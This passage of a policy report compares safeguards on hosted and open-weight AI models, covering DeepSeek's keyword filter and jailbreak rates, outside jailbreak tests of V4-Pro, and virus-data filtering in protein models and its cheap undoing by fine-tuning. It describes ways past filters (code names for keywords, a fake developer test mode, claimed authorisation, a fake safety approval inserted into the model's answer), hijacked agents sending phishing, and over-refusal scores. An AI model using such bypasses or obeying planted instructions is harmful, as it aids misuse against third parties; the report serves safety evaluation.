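Like OpenAI's biology checks, the system uses a screen that needs little compute to decide what a more compute-intensive model should examine. OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise the subject of a conversation and also runs it on the model's answers, whereas DeepSeek's screen looks for particular words in the user's message. As DeepSeek describes it, an exchange would never reach V3 if the user avoided the listed words, for example by using a code name for a chemical. The check also comes after the answer, so a user may be able to read or copy the text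 before it disappears.

### Results with and without the filter

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A version of GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or a refusal, and people who checked a sample of its labels agreed with more than 95 per cent of them. DeepSeek then added jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232 to the questions and tested the models again.

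| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks | Refusals under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
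| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Of every 1,000 jailbroken questions, R1 alone would answer 859 unsafely, and R1 with the filter would answer 43 unsafely. The filter reduces unsafe answers mostly by refusing. Only about 8 per cent of the filtered R1's responses under jailbreaks were safe answers, and the rest were refusals or unsafe answers. Refusals matter little when the question is harmful, but DeepSeek doesn't report how often the filter blocks ordinary users, who may use the same keywords innocently.

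The filtered models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions, probably because jailbreaks are easier to detect. They tend to be long and to mention rules and restrictions a lot, so they probably trigger the keyword list more often, and V3 has instructions to look for them. The jailbreaks DeepSeek collected were presumably aimed at models rather than at this filter, so the 4.3 per cent figure may not hold against someone who knows how the filter works.

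DeepSeek concludes that R1's safety without the filter is moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is roughly right for plain questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 22.0 per cent, but badly wrong under jailbreaks, where R1 gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. DeepSeek also praises R1's handling of questions about crime, but the praise fits only the filtered version. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 per cent of those questions, more than any other model in the comparison.

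DeepSeek says open models are vulnerable to jailbreaks because locally run copies have no filter. Its own table suggests this is only part of the reason. Qwen2.5 is also open-weight and did about as well as GPT-4o, although DeepSeek treats other companies' scores as including any safeguards outside the model. A developer can evidently train an open-weight model to resist jailbreaks much better than R1 did.

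R1 looks safer on public benchmarks. Across six of them it averaged 95.0 per cent with the filter, slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 85.9 per cent without it. But DeepSeek gives separate figures for the unfiltered model only on HarmBench, where R1 fell from 89.3 to 35.0 per cent, and uses the same scores for the other five benchmarks in both averages. DeepSeek attributes the HarmBench result partly to R1 reproducing copyrighted song lyrics, a failure that poses little danger. The unfiltered score rose to 58.0 per cent when DeepSeek hid R1's written reasoning, so some of the failures were in the reasoning.

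The filter also helped when DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages, raising R1's safety score from 74.2 to 85.9 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3.

### What a downloader gets

R1's weights do contain some protection. DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts, with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used its scores to reward R1 for safe behaviour near the end of training. DeepSeek acknowledges that users could undo this by fine-tuning, but its safety report includes no test of a fine-tuning attack.

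DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar risk control system, and suggests adapting the rules to their needs. Because DeepSeek has published the whole review prompt and V3 is also downloadable, a company could rebuild most of the system, though it would have to compile its own keyword list.

A smaller firm might find this expensive. DeepSeek also published versions of R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The smallest run on ordinary computers, while V3 has 671 billion parameters. It would make sense for a smaller firm to choose a lighter classifier, such as one of the gpt-oss-safeguard models OpenAI released later in 2025.

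Huawei and Zhejiang University went further and retrained the model. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reported that their DeepSeek-R1-Safe blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat but had a success rate of just over 40 per cent against jailbreaks. It was also meant to avoid politically sensitive content. A company that adds its own safeguards chooses the harms that matter to it or its government, and these may not be the most dangerous ones.

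DeepSeek's advice is useful to a company with customers, but it doesn't stop someone from running R1 privately to get harmful answers.

### V4 and the missing tests

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released preview versions of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, which has about 285 billion. According to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026), DeepSeek's terms of service govern the API, while the MIT licence covers the weights and places no limits on their use. OpenAI, by contrast, attached a usage policy to gpt-oss.

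The card describes removing personal information from the training data. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a general account of the company's models, says DeepSeek also filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement. Neither document mentions filtering out knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, or of hacking. A filter for violence would probably miss most of that knowledge, as would Google's general safety filter for Gemma 4.

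The V4 card also reports no test of a version fine-tuned to be dangerous, and names no capability threshold that would make DeepSeek withhold the weights or add safeguards. The table of contents of the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists no section on safety. For earlier models, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on what they disclose, also found no published risk thresholds and no named outside evaluators. It gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing a risk evaluation at release, which is consistent with R1's figures coming out late.

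DeepSeek says that it conducts safety assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. So it may have run dangerous-capability tests and kept them private. But a reader cannot tell from these documents what result would have stopped a release.

DeepSeek's advice on running its models privately has also become more technical in at least one place. The passage on local use in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card for an August 2026 version, recommends settings for randomness and output length but does not repeat the advice to install a filter.

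### What governments and other outsiders found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an updated R1, responded to 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, while the American models responded to 8 per cent. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

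NIST's announcement of these results was openly political. It quotes the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", and ranks DeepSeek on cost and on repeating Chinese government narratives as well as on security. That is a reason to read the comparison with some care, but the jailbreak result is hard to dismiss, because DeepSeek's own unfiltered figure for R1 was 85.9 per cent. In March 2025, the academic paper *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* had similarly found that the models handled direct harmful questions well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that R1 was riskier than V3.

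CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026, this time running the weights on rented cloud processors. It measured ability and cost but not safeguards. V4-Pro solved an estimated 32 per cent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 46 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged the model about eight months behind the leading American systems. DeepSeek had estimated the lag at three to six months, using benchmarks it chose itself.

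DeepSeek has published no dangerous-capability tests, yet even the lower estimate of V4-Pro's ability, from CAISI, puts it about level with GPT-5 overall. OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. CAISI's science tests don't measure help with weapons, so V4-Pro may be weaker than GPT-5 in that respect. But general ability at that level is a good reason to test for dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a weaker model, before publishing it.

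The most surprising outside result concerns the hosted service. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. They work at FAR.AI, the organisation that had tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The model refused every direct request about terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Three simple attacks then succeeded almost every time:

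| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that pretends to switch on a developer test mode | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A prompt claiming that the user has special authorisation | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Inserting a fake safety approval at the start of the model's own answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone wrote the first jailbreak for V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, and posted it on social media. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro, which kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. By contrast, FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found only partial ways past its safeguards. Struppek and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used or how they graded the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but that uncertainty can't explain such a large contrast.

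If the filter described in the R1 paper had been protecting the API, it should have caught many of these requests, since they concerned the subjects a keyword list would most obviously cover. The filter may protect only the chat app, it may have changed since R1, or the attacks may have got past it. DeepSeek's card for V4 doesn't describe the screening on the API. The hosted model may have been hardly better guarded there than the downloaded one.

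### Low danger, or someone else's responsibility?

DeepSeek may publish weights without a substitute for its filter because it thinks the models are not very dangerous. The models' lag behind the leading American ones would support that view, but DeepSeek mentions the lag when discussing benchmark scores, never as a safety argument. Its "moderate" rating for R1 concerns how often the model answers unsafely, not how much harm the answers could do.

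DeepSeek's own ethics statement also counts against this explanation. In it, DeepSeek warns that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. An exploit-writing benchmark from its rival Moonshot provides further evidence. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on it, and Moonshot had removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

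DeepSeek's words better fit the other explanation, that it leaves much of the responsibility to whoever deploys the model. It writes that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from how people apply it. It advises developers to add a filter, but its licence doesn't require them to. DeepSeek does train its models to behave safely before release, but it leaves others to build the strongest protection it has measured.

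DeepSeek may also have been thinking mainly about a different kind of harm. The AI misuse risks it lists are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The rules V3 applies are mostly content moderation rules, and they include compliance with local law. A company with these concerns would naturally filter its public service, where it is responsible for the output. It could do so without estimating how much its weights would help someone build a weapon, and DeepSeek has published no such estimate for R1 or in its card for V4.

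## Protein models: ESM3's filtered download and its larger hosted versions

EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models for biology, filtered the training data for the downloadable version of ESM3 but has documented no classifier for the larger versions it kept on its servers. DeepSeek, by contrast, described a filter for its hosted service and published its weights without one.

ESM3 is a protein language model. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. In training, an algorithm hides some of the letters in millions or billions of these strings, and the model learns to fill them in. To do this well, it must learn which combinations survive in nature. It can then estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, and can propose proteins that have never existed. Vaccine and drug developers want both abilities, but they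 could also help someone make a known virus or toxin more dangerous, or design a new one. Shakhnovich and Esvelt see new risks in connecting these models to laboratory experiments, because this speeds up the design of dangerous proteins as well as vaccines.

Refusal training is poorly suited to ESM3 because a request rarely reveals what the user wants the protein for. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, part of its three-dimensional structure or some keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest.

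EvolutionaryScale trained versions of ESM3 with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Larger versions solve harder design problems, according to the launch announcement, now on Biohub's site as *ESM3*. The company published the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version, ESM3-open, and offered access to ESM3 through a hosted API called Forge.

### What EvolutionaryScale removed

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes and Rives, 2025) describes how the company built the filter for ESM3-open. The company first listed about 4 million proteins that a public database labels as viral and that resemble almost nothing except other viral proteins. It then listed every protein in the database from organisms on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins List, which names dangerous pathogens and poisons. This added 147,000 non-viral proteins and another 40,000 viral ones.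 Finally, the company searched all its training data for sequences similar to anything on either list and deleted the 10.6 million matches.

EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training set after filtering, so the filter removed roughly 0.4 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8 per cent of a language model's pretraining documents to get rid of much less biology. Proteins are easier to filter because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, whereas a web page about viruses could be a school lesson or a laboratory manual. But filtering by species removes a dangerous bacterium's harmless proteins along with its toxins.

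EvolutionaryScale also removed 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords (about 14 per cent) that users could have used to describe a protein's function. The removed keywords were linked to viruses and toxins, but the company kept any that also applied to harmless proteins. ESM3-open cannot represent the removed keywords because the company deleted them from the calculation that turns keywords into input for the model. Fine-tuning the model on viral sequences would not restore them, but a user could still prompt it with a sequence or a structure.

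Before the release, outside scientists received access to ESM3-open and a technical report on its risks. They unanimously advised that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Hayes and Rives do not name the reviewers in their account of the release.

### What the filter took away

EvolutionaryScale trained a second model of the same size, with the same amount of computing, on unfiltered data, so it could measure the filter's effect directly. OpenAI could not do this for gpt-oss. In the table, the mutation scores measure how well the model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The structure score also runs from 0 to 1.

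| Test | Unfiltered model | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins (28 experiments) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins (189 experiments) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Three-dimensional structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filter weakened ESM3-open's predictions about viral mutations and left its other predictions almost unchanged. Its score of 0.17 on those mutations is no better than that of BLOSUM62, a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another. Hayes and Rives conclude that the model has "essentially no information" about how the tested families of viral proteins evolve.

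That conclusion fits the mutation test but not the structure test, where the model lost only 0.04. Viral proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins, so a model can learn much about how they fold from the proteins that remain after filtering. The unfiltered model was also not very good at viruses, and did worse on the viral experiments than EVMutation, an older statistical method that compares a protein with its known relatives. An attacker who wanted that skill already had a better public tool, so publishing the unfiltered small model might have added little risk.

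EvolutionaryScale tested ESM3-open's capabilities as released, much as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. The evaluation did not include a fine-tuning attack to test how easily someone could teach the model the missing material.

### What protected the hosted versions

EvolutionaryScale has documented no classifier for ESM3 on Forge. Hayes and Rives describe their safeguards as precautions for the open model. In the launch announcement, the company promises in general terms to evaluate models before public deployment and to adopt "precautionary guardrails", but it does not mention screening requests or designs, monitoring customers or checking identities for the API. It may have used some of these measures without announcing them.

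EvolutionaryScale did control who got API access at first. Its announcement promised to prioritise projects by their potential to advance science and benefit the world. Somebody presumably reviewed the applications, which might have deterred a careless attacker, but the stated purpose was to choose promising science. In January 2025, when the ESM3 paper appeared in Science, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announced that Forge was entering public beta, with a free preview of some models for scientists in universities and industry.

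The hosted models were probably trained on the viral proteins that the company removed from ESM3-open's training data, since it describes the filter only in connection with that model. If so, API users could use much larger models that also had knowledge of viral proteins unavailable to downloaders.

The company could easily have compared each finished design with the lists it had already made for the training filter, and held back close matches. This would catch a slightly altered version of a known toxin, but it would be less reliable for truly new designs. ESM3's best-known creation, a fluorescent protein called esmGFP, shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with its nearest known relative, so the check could miss a design that unusual.

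By March 2026, the ESM3 launch announcement had moved to the website of Biohub, which still offered the small model's weights, the Forge API and deployment through Amazon's SageMaker service. Users have to log in and accept the conditions before downloading the weights, and the licence allows them to adapt and share the model for non-commercial purposes.

### AISI's test of virus filters

On 26 October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first thorough test of whether a filter like ESM3-open's withstands fine-tuning. In a summary accompanying its post on the work, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, AISI calls such filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

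The full study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, comes from researchers at AISI, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere. They trained models from scratch with the design of ESM-2, the public predecessor of ESM3, at sizes of 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens and left a different set of proteins out of the training data for each version.

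| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Human-infecting virus families | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Because of the expense, the team trained the largest model only on the unfiltered data and with the two strictest filters.

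The team tested three skills: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins. Predictions of viral mutation effects got clearly worse only in the two largest models, whose scores fell by 0.068 and 0.124. ESM3-open, which is between those two in size, had its score fall by 0.11, so the results agree quite well even though ESM3 has a different design.

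Training without viruses hardly changed performance on other proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered version improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered one on non-viral mutations, but only 36 per cent as much on viral mutations. On the folding test, the largest filtered model did slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart on non-viral proteins.

In models with 650 million parameters, the strictest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but its effect on the viral fill-in test was only about 1.6 times as large. A developer worried mainly about human viruses could therefore get much of the benefit by removing about one protein in a thousand.

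The averages also hide large differences between viruses. A single virus family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's loss on the fill-in test, and it was the only family in which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. The unfiltered models had also performed best on that family. The filter changed almost nothing for some other families, probably because ESM-2 models already performed poorly on them, so a low score after filtering does not by itself show that the filter reduced a model's ability.

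### The price of putting the viruses back

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins they had withheld. Fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.4 per cent of each model's pretraining tokens. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

The costs below are for the most strictly filtered models. They all use the study's assumed price of four dollars an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor and its conversion from computing to dollars. The fill-in figures are for the slowest-recovering group of viral proteins.

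| Model size | Recovering the fill-in skill | Recovering mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $24 |

Even the most expensive recovery cost less than 80 dollars, and recovery for the proteins that matter most often cost much less. At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on proteins from officially listed dangerous pathogens took about 4 to 6 dollars' worth of computing, and performance on other proteins from human-infecting viruses had already recovered at the first check. If these figures carry over to ESM3-open, whose size lies between the two largest models, somebody could probably restore most of its missing skill with viruses at a similar cost.

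Recovery made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. This loss was larger than the change caused by filtering, but about a tenth or less of what the models regained on viruses, so it would hardly matter to an attacker.

Users with no interest in viruses can accidentally undo part of the filter. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average viral mutation score rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap with the unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. It still scored below an unfiltered model given the same training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no comparable recovery when they trained their filtered language models on harmless text, perhaps because the rules that govern proteins apply across species more than the facts in one article apply to another.

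The study also gives some evidence on whether bigger models are easier or harder to retrain, which experiments on language models had left unsettled. The total retraining needed rose with model size, although the researchers had guessed that bigger models would need fewer examples. Bigger models learned faster at each step but had more lost performance to recover. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to publish a large filtered model.

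The higher cost of undoing the filter on a larger model would not offer much protection, though. Suppose EvolutionaryScale had filtered its 98-billion-parameter model in the same way and published it. Undoing the filter would cost about $2,000 if the cost rose in proportion to size, or about $24,000 if it kept rising as steeply as it did between the 150-million and 650-million models. Both figures are guesses, since they extrapolate to a model more than 30 times larger and of a different design. But OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss, and even a graduate student with a research grant might be able to afford the lower figure.

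The AISI team acknowledges limits to its results. It trained each model only once, stopped at 150,000 steps instead of the 500,000 used for the original ESM-2, and tested only one family of models, which is weaker on viruses than some rivals. Longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering, but the team tried only one kind of attack, and others may take fewer resources. None of its tests measured harm, because nobody has yet worked out how much a better mutation score would help someone make a dangerous virus.

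### Evo 2

Evo 2, which models DNA instead of proteins, is a second example of this safeguard. Its developers released it openly, without a separate hosted line with different protections. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. As a result, Evo 2 did poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*.

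The developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data. Researchers have since used Evo 2, among other models, to design complete genomes for such viruses, some of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The developers wanted this selectivity, and filtering out all viruses would probably have made that work much harder.

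*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that fine-tuning quickly overcame Evo 2's data filter. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on a small set of viruses related to those its developers had excluded. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model had generalised to the excluded type. The team also found signs that filtering had not removed all of the knowledge. Probes, which are small programs trained to read a model's internal signals without changing the model, could draw out abilities that its ordinary output did not show.

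Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the ability lost to filtering came back. The AISI study made that comparison for ESM-2 and found that the fine-tuned models almost matched unfiltered ones.

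### When the missing data is public

Filters on protein models are cheap to undo largely because the removed sequences are free to download. The AISI team took its viral proteins from a public collection that biologists use every day. Filters on language models may be harder to undo if the hazardous documents are scattered or hard to assemble, but computing is not the obstacle there either. The AISI researchers estimate that one attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models costs about $50, assuming the reported 17 hours cover four fine-tuning runs.

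Fine-tuning skills are not rare among biologists. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counted 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 253 were fine-tuned versions of existing models, most often ESM-2. Some of the best uses of these models involve viruses. BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on coronavirus proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A public health team doing the same with ESM3-open would first have to train it on the viral proteins filtered out of its training data, as an attacker would.

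The AISI researchers suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. Hosting a model lets its developer control access, but it protects less if outsiders can build their own copy. On the same day as its filtering study, AISI published a separate study that tests whether AI coding agents can re-create biological tools from limited published information and considers what this means for access controls.

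Controlling data looks more promising in one respect, because withholding data on a virus family could keep a model weak on that family. When the AISI team removed only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, and training on the others did little to fill the gap. But Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 quickly learned about excluded viruses from their relatives. Both findings could hold if knowledge transfers easily between close relatives but not between distant families. A restriction would then have to cover a dangerous virus's close relatives too. It would also come too late for sequences that are already public, so it could protect only data that laboratories have not yet collected or published.

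## What a developer's choice of safeguard says about its judgement

EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data of the ESM3 model it published. It controlled access to the larger ESM3 models and apparently did not filter their training data. These choices might suggest, but do not prove, that the company trusts filtering to protect models people can download and access controls to protect models it hosts. Other developers' choices could be read the same way. The table compares seven developers, including Thinking Machines, which published its Inkling models in July 2026 and explained its reasons at unusual length.

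| Developer and models | Safeguards on the hosted model | Safeguards in the open weights | Was the open model weaker? | Did the developer test a fine-tuned version? | What the open release rested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent to Astra; gpt-oss | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, bans | CBRN filter, less biology data, refusal training | Yes | Yes | Staying below High after fine-tuning; similar open models already public |
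| Meta: Muse Spark line; Muse Spark Open | Data filter, safety training, guardrails, monitoring | The same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, with extra safety training | Weaker than Muse Wonder | None announced | Meeting thresholds that Meta has not explained |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon; Gemma 4 | Classifiers, internal detectors, monitors, account enforcement | General data filters, refusal training | Yes | None reported | Not stated |
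| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3.1 Pro | A filter on the earlier K3; little published since | Hacking material left out of later training | No, apparently the same model | None known | Staying behind the best hosted models in hacking |
| DeepSeek: R1 and V4 | Keyword list and a reviewing model, at least for R1 | Safety training | No, the same models | None reported | No stated threshold |
| EvolutionaryScale: ESM3 | Selection of early applicants; no documented classifier | Viral and toxin proteins removed | Yes | None reported | Outside scientists' advice that benefits outweighed risks |
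| Thinking Machines: Inkling | A fine-tuning service that it can supervise | Refusal training, loosely described data filtering | No, the same model | Yes | Little added risk compared with other open models |

To get from these choices to what the developers believe, an argument needs three premises:

1. The developer could have used either classifiers or data filtering on either model.
2. It chose between them according to how well it thinks each one works.
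3. The safeguards it lists are the ones its release decision rested on.

Developers' choices only partly support the conclusion that they trust classifiers for hosted models and training-data filtering for open ones. Only OpenAI, Moonshot and EvolutionaryScale have named a dangerous subject that they removed from an open model's training data, and Moonshot apparently did the same for the model it hosts.

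### What an absent classifier reveals

Developers could not have guarded either model with classifiers, because they can't make people who download a model run a classifier. Casper and colleagues leave output filters out of their catalogue of safeguards for open models because it includes only methods that users cannot trivially disable. OpenAI would have released gpt-oss without ChatGPT Agent's monitors however good it thought they were.

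An observer might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer rates classifiers highly. The developer then publishes its model's weights without an enforced classifier. Every developer that publishes weights has to do so without one, so the observer's estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

Filtering is different because it works on any model the developer trains. Suppose that developers who rate filtering highly use it on their hosted models 60 per cent of the time, and other developers use it 20 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks a developer is 50 per cent likely to rate filtering highly should raise that estimate to 75 per cent if the developer uses it on a hosted model, and lower it to 33 per cent if not. These figures are invented, but the estimate would move in the same directions whenever developers who rate filtering highly use it more often than the others.

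An observer also has to know whether the filter exists, and developers often don't say. In a Fortune interview, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI could point only to OpenAI's hints that it had filtered the training data for both gpt-oss and GPT-4o. A developer's silence about filtering is much weaker evidence than an admission that it did none.

Some developers that host their models have also disclosed work on data filtering. OpenAI built its CBRN filter for a hosted model and reused it for gpt-oss. Meta listed data filtering among the safeguards for Muse Spark when that model was available only on its servers. Anthropic, which hosts its main models, ran the filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues. These companies evidently think filtering may be worth having even where classifiers are available.

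ESM3 comes closest to a real split between hosted and open-weight safeguards, because EvolutionaryScale could have filtered every version and apparently filtered only the smallest. That choice reflects the company's judgement, but we can't tell which judgement it made. It could have thought that filtering worked poorly on large models, or that virus researchers using the hosted versions needed the proteins that filtering removes.

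Mistral, a French developer known for open weights, shows the opposite mismatch. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that it had published only a framework for moderating what users type, and no tests of dangerous abilities. Someone who downloads a Mistral model can ignore that framework. Mistral surely knew this, so the framework more likely reflects what its business customers wanted than a belief that moderation protects downloaded models.

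### Reasons other than effectiveness

A developer may think a safeguard works well and still avoid it because it would hinder legitimate users. Filtering training data withholds knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks. With a classifier on a server, the developer can make exceptions, as OpenAI does for vetted security professionals.

Models with strict safeguards may also refuse harmless requests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares models on FORTRESS, a safety test that includes both attacks and harmless requests. Claude Fable 5, a hosted Anthropic model, scored 96.0 per cent on the attacks but only 55.1 per cent on the harmless requests, so it probably refused many of them. Inkling scored 78.0 and 95.9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both, with 82.4 and 98.1 per cent, so resisting more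 attacks doesn't always mean refusing more harmless requests. But a company that can relax its rules for trusted customers has more room to be strict with everyone else, while a company that publishes weights has to choose one setting for all users.

The choice of safeguard also depends on when a company decides to publish a model. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove afterwards. A company that decides to publish after pretraining has therefore missed the best time to filter the data. Muse Spark Open has the same base as a hosted model, so Meta could add safety training for the open release but could not have filtered the pretraining data without starting again. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on an existing model, so it could remove material only from the later stages of training. Neither choice shows what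 the company would have done with a fresh start.

The choice of safeguard can also reflect how a developer makes money. According to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*, Thinking Machines expects to earn its revenue from hosting and customising models on its Tinker service, not from Inkling itself. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) likewise describes a company focused on customisation instead of beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Such a company has a reason to publish weights that customers can easily adapt and to avoid removing whole subjects from them. Meta had the opposite incentive in April, when it was trying to recover what it had spent on Muse Spark.

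The law can also lead developers to guard hosted and open-weight models differently. Özcan and colleagues describe the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed models, but because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, it encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model. A developer could follow this advice and end up with monitoring on its hosted model and training measures in its open one without comparing the two methods. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. DeepSeek's hosted filter, which has rules against profanity and breaches of local law, looks much like a response to that kind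 of regulation.

### What the gpt-oss decision rested on

The third premise, that developers rely on the safeguards they list, is weakest for gpt-oss. OpenAI named the dangerous subject it had filtered, but it justified the release by citing the model's scores after malicious fine-tuning and the similar open models already public. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss* gives the same two reasons and also leaves out the filter.

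OpenAI's changes to the training data could still have helped indirectly by lowering the scores. But o4-mini, which had more biology data, scored about as well on biology and was also below High, so gpt-oss would probably have passed without the halving. No published test shows whether it would also have passed without the CBRN filter.

Researchers disagree about what to make of OpenAI's negative result on filtering. Casper and colleagues describe OpenAI's filtering as ineffective, and suggest that filtering works or fails depending on how a developer carries it out. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds it hard to reconcile OpenAI's result with the positive ones from his own team and from Anthropic, which used different methods and reached the same broad conclusion. He wants more public research, especially on how filtering changes with scale. A commenter on the same page argues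 that a model can't be very smart if it knows a lot of chemistry and biology and still can't work out the dangerous part. If that's right, filtering will fail on strong models, which need it most. Rathi and Radford found the reverse, but their models were far too small to settle the question.

The other two developers that named what they removed, EvolutionaryScale and Moonshot, might well have also published their models unfiltered. The outside scientists who advised EvolutionaryScale examined the filtered model, so the filter may have influenced their advice. But an older public method already predicted viral mutations better than the unfiltered version did. Moonshot's test version, which was trained with the hacking material, would probably have met the company's release rule too.

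### How Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling

Thinking Machines has written most directly about deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* begins with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted Anthropic model that reportedly found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines concludes that publishing weights indiscriminately would not be safe, because it is unclear whether such abilities would help defenders or attackers more.

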